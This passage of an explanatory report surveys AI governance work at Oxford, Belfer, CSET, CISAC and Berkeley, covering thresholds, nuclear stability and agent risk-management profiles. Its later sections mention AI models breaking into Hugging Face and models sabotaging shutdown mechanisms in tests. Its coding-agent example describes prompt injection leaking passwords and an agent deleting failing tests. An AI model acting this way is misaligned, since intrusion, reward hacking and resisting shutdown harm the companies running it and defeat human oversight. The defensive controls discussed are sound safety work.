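Their evidence that such systems work is mixed. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but aircraft and navigation also improved enormously over that period. The share of countries complying with the money laundering recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals still launder.

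The harder problem is that AI models, unlike cars, don't have to physically cross a border. Anyone can download an open model, and a customs officer can't see which model helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that the major powers agree less about AI than they did about aviation. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries and two of the largest markets, so threats to restrict trade would be least effective against the two countries whose participation matters most.

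### Risk tiers and the survey on thresholds

A certificate's value depends on the standard behind it, and developers don't yet share a standard for how dangerous a model is. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly rely on these documents (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* report argues that the variety of frameworks has encouraged experiments but makes companies hard to compare. For example, one company's second-highest risk level may be equivalent to another's highest. The initiative brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to begin work on a common scale, and says that completing it will take more work.

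Tiers require thresholds, the points at which a developer must do something more. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford initiative worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts to rate how far they agreed with 98 statements. 166 experts took part, and 116 of them finished.

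The survey distinguished four kinds of threshold. One is based on the computing power used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. A red line marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A risk threshold is based on the probability and severity of harm.

Respondents broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should disclose when it crosses one. They also worried that companies would underestimate risks to stay below the thresholds.

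Respondents disagreed about using computing power to set thresholds. Supporters pointed out that it is easy to measure and check, while opponents said that companies can game the measure and that it soon goes out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case in favor. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that computing power doesn't equal capability and that capability doesn't equal risk. Cohere has an interest in the answer because it develops models, but both claims are correct. The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Heim and Koessler want the measure to pick out models for closer examination, and most respondents agreed that it shouldn't decide by itself whether a risk is unacceptable.

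Agreeing on how to justify a number proved harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds, which cap the risk itself, for example by limiting how much an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. These are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit what people actually care about, but they are harder to apply reliably because there have been too few AI catastrophes to estimate the risk from past cases, as aviation regulators can with crashes. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. The survey's respondents had no agreed way to justify either kind, and did not agree on how many tiers there should be.

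Some respondents questioned whether thresholds were a suitable tool. The survey included no direct question about this, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its wording may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Most invitees also came from the OECD's network of AI experts. The results are a decent guide to what policy specialists were debating in 2024, but they don't reliably measure how many people support thresholds.

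### A frontier model for the middle powers

The third proposal is much more ambitious. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls on countries such as France, Canada and South Korea to build frontier AI together. Seven of its 29 authors listed the Oxford initiative as an affiliation, including the lead drafter, Charles Martinet. Yoshua Bengio was another author.

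They argue that countries without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. Buying American or Chinese systems lets the supplier cut off access, raise the price or copy the country's data, while avoiding those systems may leave the country behind economically and militarily. Open models solve only part of the problem, since the most capable ones may become too dangerous, or too valuable, for governments to let companies release them.

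The case for pooling is that training costs, unlike running costs, don't rise with the number of users, so ten countries can share the bill for a single training run. The blueprint puts the cost of a leading training run at about $480 million in 2025 and assumes it grows 2.4-fold a year, reaching about $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster for such a run would cost about $21 billion. According to a footnote, the method behind these figures is unreliable.

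Abecassis and colleagues propose a few central facilities, shared funding and licenses, and managers who can act without waiting for every member to agree. They cite Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as examples. They also propose investing in research into reliable systems, where a newcomer might compete without matching American spending.

Their evidence on talent is weaker than it sounds. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a researcher who left France for California twenty years ago and has no plans to return. Hardware is also a problem because, as they concede, the partnership would still depend on American chips. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the rest of the G7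 had the equivalent of 79,000. Five planned European gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips, but Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion in capital spending that year.

The proposal also conflicts with the program's own premise that close races are dangerous, because adding a strong competitor will usually shrink the leader's lead. According to the proposal, a responsible project could attract researchers away from careless ones and start a race to the top. That might happen, but the proposal also promises members stronger armed forces and economic advantages, which are the usual reasons for racing. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* avoids the conflict by combining a single international facility with a ban on advanced development anywhere else, but it is much less likely to attract governments.

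The blueprint makes more sense as an answer to concentrated power than to loss of control. It adds that members would benefit even if they never reached the frontier, since they would be left with trained staff, data and computing centers. In that case the project would be a large industrial policy, and governments should probably judge it as one.

### China, Parliament and agentic inequality

The same concern about dependence motivated the Oxford researchers' 2026 evidence to British MPs on access to frontier AI. Dependence is a more immediate problem than most of those in Dafoe's agenda. A hospital or an intelligence agency could lose a service it relies on even if no AI system went out of control.

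The initiative has also kept working with Chinese scholars while their governments compete. In July 2025 it held a workshop in Shanghai with Tsinghua University, Concordia AI and others on how to spot emerging AI dangers and respond to an emergency, according to AIGI. Chinese, European and American legal scholars met separately in Oxford to discuss AI law. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues) has Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Yi Zeng and Lu Chuanying among its authors. These contacts can't bind a government, but they let each side reach people who already understand the problem.

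Other work has little to do with catastrophe. Matthew Sharp led a paper on "agentic inequality", meaning differences in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise because some people have better AI agents than others, or have agents when others don't. For example, a tenant might dispute a rent increase with a free agent while the landlord uses an expensive one, or a hundred of them. Even if all the agents worked as intended, the tenant would be worse off. Neither an alignment test nor a threshold for dangerous capabilities would detect this. The social impacts workstream also studies how AI could cause parts of the financial system to fail.

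### How much influence?

The Oxford Martin School says that the initiative's research informs policy discussions at the UN and in the EU, the UK and the US. Parts of that claim are documented. Ziosi was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice. India's technology ministry made the initiative's New Delhi meeting an official event before India's summit. OECD staff co-wrote the thresholds survey. The OECD then held a session on thresholds with the UK AI Security Institute at the 2025 Paris summit, according to an OECD post also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

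This proves that the researchers took part, but it is harder to find a decision that would have gone differently without them. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs worked as a group, so an outsider can't tell which provisions came from Ziosi. The OECD was already interested in thresholds when the survey began.

The claim about affiliates in senior posts is weaker still, partly because some held those posts before they became affiliates. Reed Schuler, for instance, had already advised the US climate envoy John Kerry. Oxford learns about government from such people, but it can't take credit for their earlier work there.

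The large proposals have had less visible effect. The International AI Organization doesn't exist three years after Trager and colleagues described it. In December 2024 the initiative published a paper on what a British frontier AI bill, which the paper called forthcoming, could do for international governance. Two years later, Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before any such bill.

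## International security centers: AI as a matter of state power

Oxford's proposed International AI Organization would need the United States and China to agree on a great deal. Scholars at international security centers start from the possibility that the two countries won't. They think AI changes the balance of power between states because it affects weapons, espionage and economic strength. They want to study AI's dangers with tools from the study of nuclear weapons and cyber conflict: deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening a response), crisis stability (making sure neither side gains by striking first), arms control and intelligence analysis.

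These tools have worked between governments that distrusted each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. Whether the tools will work for AI depends on how closely models resemble missiles, and the two differ in several respects.

### Belfer, CISAC and CSET

Harvard's Belfer Center published an early statement of this view, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in 2017. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it for Jason Matheny, who then ran the US intelligence services' research agency. They predicted that AI would transform security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. They wanted the US government to keep its technological lead and reduce the risk of catastrophe, but saw that AI would be difficult to manage because it could be cheap, had many civilian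 uses and was hard for outsiders to monitor.

More recently the center has tried to measure the balance of power directly. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 3,375 data points on 25 countries and five technologies, converts them to a common scale and takes a weighted sum. The United States came first in AI because of its money, computing power and algorithms, while China led in data and skilled people. The gap between the two therefore depends partly on the relative weights of computing power and skilled people. Users of the online version can change the weights, which is more candid than a fixed ranking, but nobody knows which weights are right.

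Other Belfer staff are building AI tools for diplomats. Their *Computational Statecraft* project, originally called Move37, combines language models with numerical simulators for use in negotiations and conflict management. The center also hires people straight from government. It says its faculty now includes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China. The Biden White House introduced the 2022 controls on selling advanced chips to China, so students can learn from people who made such decisions, though those people are poorly placed to judge whether the decisions were wise.

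Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) has brought scientists and political scientists together since 1983. Its most useful contribution to this subject may be Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which predates modern AI. Sagan, a political scientist, searched American military records for nuclear near-accidents and found that backup systems and alarms had sometimes caused the trouble they were supposed to prevent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a physicist by training who studies cyber policy at CISAC, accepts that AI could make jobs such as predictive maintenance more efficient, but argues that some of its risks in nuclear systems are inherent in machine learning.

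Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with Matheny as director and $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funds Oxford's program. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who helped found CSET, is now its executive director. Its staff, some of whom read Chinese, compile data on papers, patents, talent and chips. For one 2025 report, they examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military and found newer commercial vendors working alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the findings informed congressional oversight of American chip exports. This method works well for activities that leave public records, but it can't reveal secret purchases or how well the military's purchases work.

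### How AI could make a crisis less stable

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system didn't use machine learning, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses the case to explain why AI might make such an error more dangerous. Horowitz is a political scientist and former Pentagon official who takes both sides of the argument seriously.

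Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability q that the enemy is about to attack. Being hit first would cause damage b. Striking first would lead to less damage, a, because the enemy would have fewer missiles left to retaliate with. The expected damage from waiting is q × b, so a leader who wants to minimize expected damage strikes once q exceeds a/b. If both sides have missiles that would survive a first strike, a is nearly as large as b. With a = 90 and b = 100, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack. If striking first would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, a might fall to 30, and the leader would need to be only slightly more than 30% sure. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason for fear. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

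AI could lower the threshold for using missiles by making them easier to find. Drones could follow mobile launchers on land, seabed sensors could detect submarines, and algorithms could combine the results almost immediately. A country that expected its missiles to be found and destroyed would be under pressure to use them early.

AI could also distort q. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, since there are no records of real nuclear ones. Even if the system were very accurate, most of its alarms would be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Over 10 million such days, it would detect 990 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Any one alarm would therefore mean only a 9% chance of attack,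 but an officer who trusted the system completely would treat the attack as certain.

Psychologists call such misplaced trust automation bias. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

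Time pressure makes both problems worse. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a leader perhaps ten minutes to decide. If AI also speeds up conventional war, a government might fear losing its command centers before it could decide anything. It might then plan to launch as soon as it received a warning, or let local commanders launch without further orders. Either policy removes the delay in which somebody like Petrov could notice a mistake.

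The victim of an intrusion into a military network often can't tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing to disable the network. This matters most where the same network carries conventional and nuclear orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it is easy to imagine an AI agent entering such a network without orders from anyone. During a crisis, a government that traced the intrusion to an American company would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

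Horowitz has good replies to parts of this. Even after an attacker finds a launcher, it can move before a missile arrives, and the attacker would have to hit nearly all the launchers at once. Small underwater drones have limited power and can't communicate easily, so tracking submarines requires advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. Commanders also dislike weapons they can't control. Faster detection could give a leader more time to think, and Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, list greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits.

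The reply about submarines seems stronger than the one about military caution. Militaries are cautious when they feel secure, but Horowitz himself expects countries that doubt their missiles would survive an attack, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. He also concedes that the danger from surveillance would grow if AI progressed faster than most experts assume. Experts have underestimated progress before. In a 2017 survey he cites, the average AI researcher expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but OpenAI's models proved a major conjecture nine years later.

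It is hard to find out how far any military has gone in adopting AI. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* portrays the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) argues that nuclear uses are clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both could be right if AI influences nuclear decisions indirectly, through the conventional systems that supply the information. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) finds that researchers have paid relatively little attention to this route.

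A 2026 study at King's College London put language models through simulated nuclear crises, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* counts it as one of scores of similar projects. Such simulations don't settle much, because a chatbot's behavior when playing a president is weak evidence about software that would sort radar signals.

The most popular safeguard is a promise to keep a human "in the loop". In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the promise covers only the last step of a long process. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), slides for a meeting of the Pugwash disarmament movement, Lin asks whether a president who gets all information from screens run by GPT is really in the loop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Ford also thinks AI is more likely to advise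 leaders on nuclear decisions than to launch weapons.

More useful safeguards would target each part of the argument. Missiles that can survive an attack keep a close to b, so hiding them better may do more good than any rule about AI. Commanders can keep q realistic by requiring confirmation from an independent sensor that doesn't share the algorithm's training data, and by training officers to expect false alarms. Horowitz and CSET's Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence in it, so a short course could do harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes assessing hazards such as automation bias and software vulnerabilities as AI enters these systems. Cyber intrusions are the hardest to prevent, because governments would have to stop spying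 on the systems that interest them most.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear arms control depends heavily on material that inspectors can count. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as roughly what a first bomb might need, and nobody can make either without large industrial equipment. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since they are physical objects that very few factories can make. But a kilogram of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is now, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given model needs. Chips also have many harmless uses.

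Large data centers are comparable to nuclear reactors in that satellites can find them, because they need so much power and cooling. But satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a model for cyberattacks or streaming films. Arms controllers would need some way to check what the chips are doing, which is a separate technical problem.

Few organizations can build a frontier model, just as only nine states have nuclear weapons. Most of these organizations are American or Chinese, so a deal between the two governments could cover most of them, though it might not for long. Rosenbach and colleagues took the 2025 models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba as a sign that the American lead was more vulnerable than people had assumed.

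A bigger difference is who owns the technology. Companies such as DuPont built parts of the American bomb program, but the government owned the result and decided who could know about it. Today companies own the AI models and sell them to the public and to armies. CSET notes that the Pentagon made agreements with seven large technology companies to bring AI into classified systems. A treaty between governments would have to bind companies that can move staff and servers abroad.

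The analogy with nuclear warheads is weakest on copying, because AI models are much easier to copy. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could download it in about 27 minutes, and the owner would still have the original. A competitor may not need to steal the file, because it can train its own model on the answers of the existing one, a method called "distillation". American officials increasingly worry that Chinese companies are copying advanced models this way.

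So the analogy works best for chips and data centers, which can be controlled before a model exists, and worst for finished models. It also works for crisis stability, because stability with any technology depends on what leaders fear and how long they have to think.

Nuclear deterrence transfers less well to AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction. Nuclear deterrence is stable when a country can safely wait because it could still retaliate after an attack. But sabotage works only before the rival's project succeeds, so a government that is unsure how close its rival has come has a reason to act early, the same pressure that makes a nuclear crisis dangerous.

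### Who does AI safety research

Rival governments will find it easier to cooperate on AI safety if both have experts who work on it. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, a free data platform, estimates who publishes AI safety research. CSET staff labeled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, such as keyword searches, and kept those that were right for at least 74% of the articles they flagged. They used these rules to label many more articles, trained a classifier on those articles, and ran it on every AI article in their database with an English title or abstract. An article counts once for each country where at least one of its authors works.

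The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 11,829 AI safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, or 12%. Germany has 5%, Britain and India have 4% each, and Canada has 3%. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 145 articles among the most cited tenth, more than any other organization, while Carnegie Mellon has 126.

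| Years covered | US share | China share | US share of most cited | China share of most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The first two rows come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. Much of the apparent collapse in the American share is probably an artifact. The second edition counted about 45,000 articles, so its American total was about 13,500. The third edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, a year in which Americans published more, yet its American total is lower. The likely reason is a change in the data. The new edition uses more accurate information about where authors work, according to the Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

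The Chinese figures need even more caution. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, so the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese. China's real share is probably higher than 12%, but these data don't show by how much. The count also leaves out unpublished company and military research from every country.

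CSET's deliberately broad definition of safety covers bias, explainability and reliability as well as alignment, but excludes most policy research. A paper on how well a car's camera works in fog would count, and the car-parts maker Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people in either country work on loss of control. Even under this definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research in the first two editions.

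### Does this work feed an arms race?

Critics fear that scholars who describe AI as a contest between states make the contest worse. Officials who keep hearing that a rival is catching up will want to move faster and may treat safety rules as a handicap. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, from the US Defense Department's Irregular Warfare Center, criticizes treating the competition entirely as a race to win.

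The centers' activities offer some evidence for the charge. CSET called its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". One of the main findings in Belfer's index ends with advice on keeping the West competitive. Belfer also takes part in the competition it studies, which makes it hard to be neutral. In 2025 it launched QLab, which helps Harvard and MIT students start companies whose products have both military and civilian uses.

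Defenders reply that the rivalry exists whether or not anyone studies it. The Chinese army was buying AI before CSET read its contracts, and they argue that the alternative to careful data is guesswork. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s partly supports them. American analysts and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and their warnings contributed to an expansion of American forces. Satellite photographs later showed that the estimates were wrong and the Soviets had only a handful of these missiles.

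Better data doesn't always calm people down. In the model of competing AI teams that Dafoe cites, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind has a stronger reason to drop its precautions than one that doesn't know. The missile data was reassuring because it showed that America was ahead. An accurate finding that China had nearly caught up would probably have the opposite effect.

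The reply therefore works as a defense of collecting data and publishing it, for example as a count of contracts, but not of telling officials how to win. Both centers also do work that doesn't fit the charge. In 2025, CSET held a workshop on AI that automates AI research, which is a danger no matter which country builds it first. In July of that year, four Belfer scholars traveled to Beijing and Shanghai to discuss strategic stability and ways to reduce nuclear risk.

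### Export controls and talks with China

CSET's researchers generally favor controls on what China can buy. In an April 2026 article for the Emerging Technology Observatory, Cole McFaul used the Chinese army's procurement documents to argue for limiting China's access to advanced American computing power. If civilian companies supply the army, a ban that covers only military buyers won't keep chips out of military projects. Hanna Dohmen, another CSET analyst, said in late 2025 that China's chip industry still lagged significantly because of American and allied controls on manufacturing equipment.

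CSET has an interest in the export controls it analyzes. Alan Estevez, who ran them at the Commerce Department under Biden, gave the keynote at CSET's symposium and joined its advisory board. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, and researchers outside CSET also see the controls as a real constraint. Rosenbach and colleagues list the controls among the obstacles China must overcome to close the gap in AI. But they also describe how China is using its size to reduce its dependence on imports, and point out that no country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so American controls depend on allies. At Princeton, Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits to become more intrusive and less effective as training gets cheaper.

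The evidence supports a modest case for export controls. They have slowed China's chip industry, which gives the United States time, but they do much less to limit distillation or open models. They also make China less willing to discuss AI with the United States.

Nobody at these centers seems to think the 2024 agreement on nuclear decisions is enough. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, treats it as only a starting point. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. Governments would have a forum for discussing accidents and would share information about military systems that use machine learning. The United States and China could build it on their existing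 talks about maritime incidents.

This is more realistic than a ban because it requires neither side to give up a weapon, and both would like to avoid an unintended war. It would work best for drones and ships. At sea, each navy could usually see whose vessel had come too close and complain to the other. But after a cyber intrusion by an AI agent on a rented server, the two governments might first have to work out whose agent it was, possibly within minutes.

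## Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity: turning risks into management standards

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) write standards for managing AI risks. They think organizations manage these risks only when someone turns broad worries into tasks, each with an owner, a test and a point at which work stops. For example, an AI agent that broke into a network would be easier to trace to the company running it if that company kept good logs and had made someone responsible for stopping the agent.

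Their model is information security. An instruction like "Keep customer data safe" is much harder to act on than a specific one like "The database administrator closes the accounts of former employees within a day, and an auditor checks every quarter." An outsider can also see whether the specific instruction was followed. But a company can complete every task and still miss the danger. In September 2013, assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from Target, and its staff failed to act on alerts from its own security software.

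### The NIST framework and its profiles

The center builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wanted a sepsis alarm like Epic's could use them as follows. To govern, it would put a named executive in charge of decisions about the alarm's risks. To map, it would record who responds to the alerts, which patients a mistake could hurt and how many missed cases it will accept, then decide whether to go ahead. To measure, it would test the alarm on its own patients before switching it on, and regularly afterwards. To manage, it would act on the results, switching the alarm off if necessary. The measuring step would probably have exposed the poor accuracy of Epic's tool much sooner.

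Because the framework has to apply to both a sepsis alarm and a chatbot, it gives little detail about either. One of its items, Map 1.5, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A company could meet this requirement by documenting a tolerance for almost any risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) also warns that the framework's actions are not a checklist.

A risk-management profile adds the missing detail for one kind of system. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes use-case profiles as the four functions adapted to a particular setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Anyone can write a profile, and the Berkeley researchers have written two.

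### The profile for general-purpose AI

The first profile, published in 2023, is for developers of the largest general-purpose models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) revised it in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Developers can't map every setting in which people will use such models, so the profile gives each task to whoever has much better information or ability than the others involved. The developer would therefore check whether a model helps people make weapons, because a hospital that rents the model can't, while the hospital would check how it performs on patients.

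They name nine steps as the minimum. One is for managers to explicitly decide whether to continue before each major investment in developing or releasing a model. Managers base this decision on the other steps, which include setting a limit on acceptable risk, listing foreseeable misuses and having red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) test the model. A less obvious step is to track important risks that nobody can measure yet, because managers would otherwise tend to treat a risk with no number as no risk.

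The profile also covers research projects and models that a developer never intends to release, on the grounds that anyone inside the organization could still misuse them. The EU's AI Act exempts much of this activity. Berkeley's choice looks better after the Hugging Face breach, though it was easier to make because the profile is not binding.

Barrett and colleagues based some of their guidance on what OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing. That makes it practical but also less likely to include anything the industry would refuse to do. They are firmer about models that anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. They want developers to release such models in stages before making them downloadable.

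The center also published a retrospective test of the guidance on existing models. A test like this can show that the instructions are clear enough to follow, but not that following them would have changed a developer's decisions.

### Where should a developer stop?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which risks from their models would become intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) tried to help the companies and their governments set these thresholds. The first draft covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop and written comments, the group widened its definition to include severe harm to human rights, equality and the economy, whether from misuse, malfunction or a long chain of events. The final list has eight risk categories, ranging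 from weapons of mass destruction to discrimination.

The paper is most useful on how to handle uncertainty. Suppose a developer asks volunteers to plan a simulated attack, some with the model and some with only an internet search, and decides that a 10-point improvement from using the model would be intolerable. The average improvement is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 14. The developer would pass the model if it looked only at the average, but not if it looked at the top of the interval. Raman and colleagues say an overlap like this should lead to a larger study, which can get expensive. Four times as many volunteers would roughly halve the width of the interval, and if the average stayed at 8, the top would still be 11.

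They also want a margin of safety. For a model that anyone will be able to download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. When setting some thresholds, they would not count a model's safeguards, since users can often get around them.

Many developers measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to existing dangers. Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with an internet search but object to relying on comparisons with other models. If each new model could be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, though no single release would have looked like a big step.

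The thresholds are less precise. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the limit if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources to someone planning an attack. For cyberattacks, it crosses the limit if it has enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated ones, as the models that broke into Hugging Face arguably do. The paper's examples of numerical thresholds leave the numbers blank, such as an increase of "x%" in the reach of misinformation. Raman and colleagues say that they aren't drawing the red lines, and that companies alone shouldn't draw them either, because societies differ in how much risk they will accept. That is a good reason for academics not to choose the numbers alone, but a developer can't apply a threshold until someone fills in the number.

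### Why agents needed their own profile

The 2025 profile left agents for a later version. Model tests measure what a model can produce, but the danger from an agent also depends on what it can access. For example, a model that is fairly harmless in a chat window may be very dangerous with an administrator's password.

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the 67-page document argues that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions, because abilities combine and agents affect one another. It recommends more oversight for agents with more autonomy. If people can't see enough of an agent's reasoning, the profile advises treating the agent as untrusted and containing it, whatever its intentions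 seem to be.

### Applying the profile to a coding agent

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs. The agent will read customer complaints, change the code, test the result and install it on the company's servers. The profile leaves most of the settings to the company, so another firm could reasonably choose different ones.

The profile has six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the user only watches. This agent plans its own work and asks permission only before risky steps, so it seems to be at about L4. PPC Land reports that the profile calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions at L4 and L5. The team that wants the agent has a reason to call it L3 to avoid these requirements, so somebody outside that team should choose the level.

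The most obvious risk is a bad repair that takes the service offline. The risks from combining permissions are easier to overlook. Reading configuration files and using the internet are each fairly safe, but an agent that does both could send the company's passwords to a stranger, for example because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a public code library that the agent reads. The agent might also delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, which is a form of reward hacking (meeting the measure of success without doing the job). If it shares work with other agents, a malicious instruction could spread among them like a computer worm.

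Engineers would test the agent on a copy of the servers with invented customer data. They would plant malicious instructions, cut off the database halfway through a job, impose a tight deadline and order the agent to stop. They would also compare its work with that of human engineers on similar bugs, and test it with any agents it will work alongside. Even if the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If it encountered one such instruction a day, that could mean about one leak a month.

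The company therefore can't rely on the tests alone and has to limit the damage a failure could do. The profile recommends the security principle of least privilege. The agent could edit a working copy of the code but not open the live customer database. It could download only from approved sites, its passwords would expire at the end of each job, and a person would approve every change to the live servers. Software outside the model, such as a firewall, would enforce these limits, because an attacker may be able to persuade the model to ignore them.

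Finally, the company needs to decide when to shut the agent down. If the agent tries to open any system outside its permissions, the monitoring software suspends it and cancels its passwords without waiting for a human. For a less serious problem, such as an unusual number of downloads, the agent loses internet access but keeps working. A named engineer can also stop it by hand, and it stays off until someone finds the cause. Some shutdowns will be false alarms that waste a day's work. After several of these, somebody will want to relax the rule, and refusing may be the owner's main job.

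Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticizes the profile's controls, arguing that a checkpoint after a certain time or number of actions comes too late because the agent may already have made the important decisions. This criticism is true of timers but unfair to the profile as a whole. According to PPC Land, the profile also recommends checking plans before the agent carries them out and requiring human review of high-risk actions.

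Its point about delegation is better, since stopping an agent doesn't stop other agents to which it has already given work and passwords. In the coding example, the company would have to make any helper agents use the same temporary passwords, so that canceling those passwords stopped every agent. Stanford Law School also complains that the profile cites models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests but doesn't explain how a mechanism would survive such an attempt. The critic promotes a rival list of 48 controls but calls Berkeley's profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing risks from agents.

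The profile acknowledges that many ways of measuring these risks are underdeveloped and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models. It also acknowledges that thorough logs can become a form of surveillance. A record of everything the coding agent does would contain a lot about the engineers who work with it.

### How companies' own rules compare

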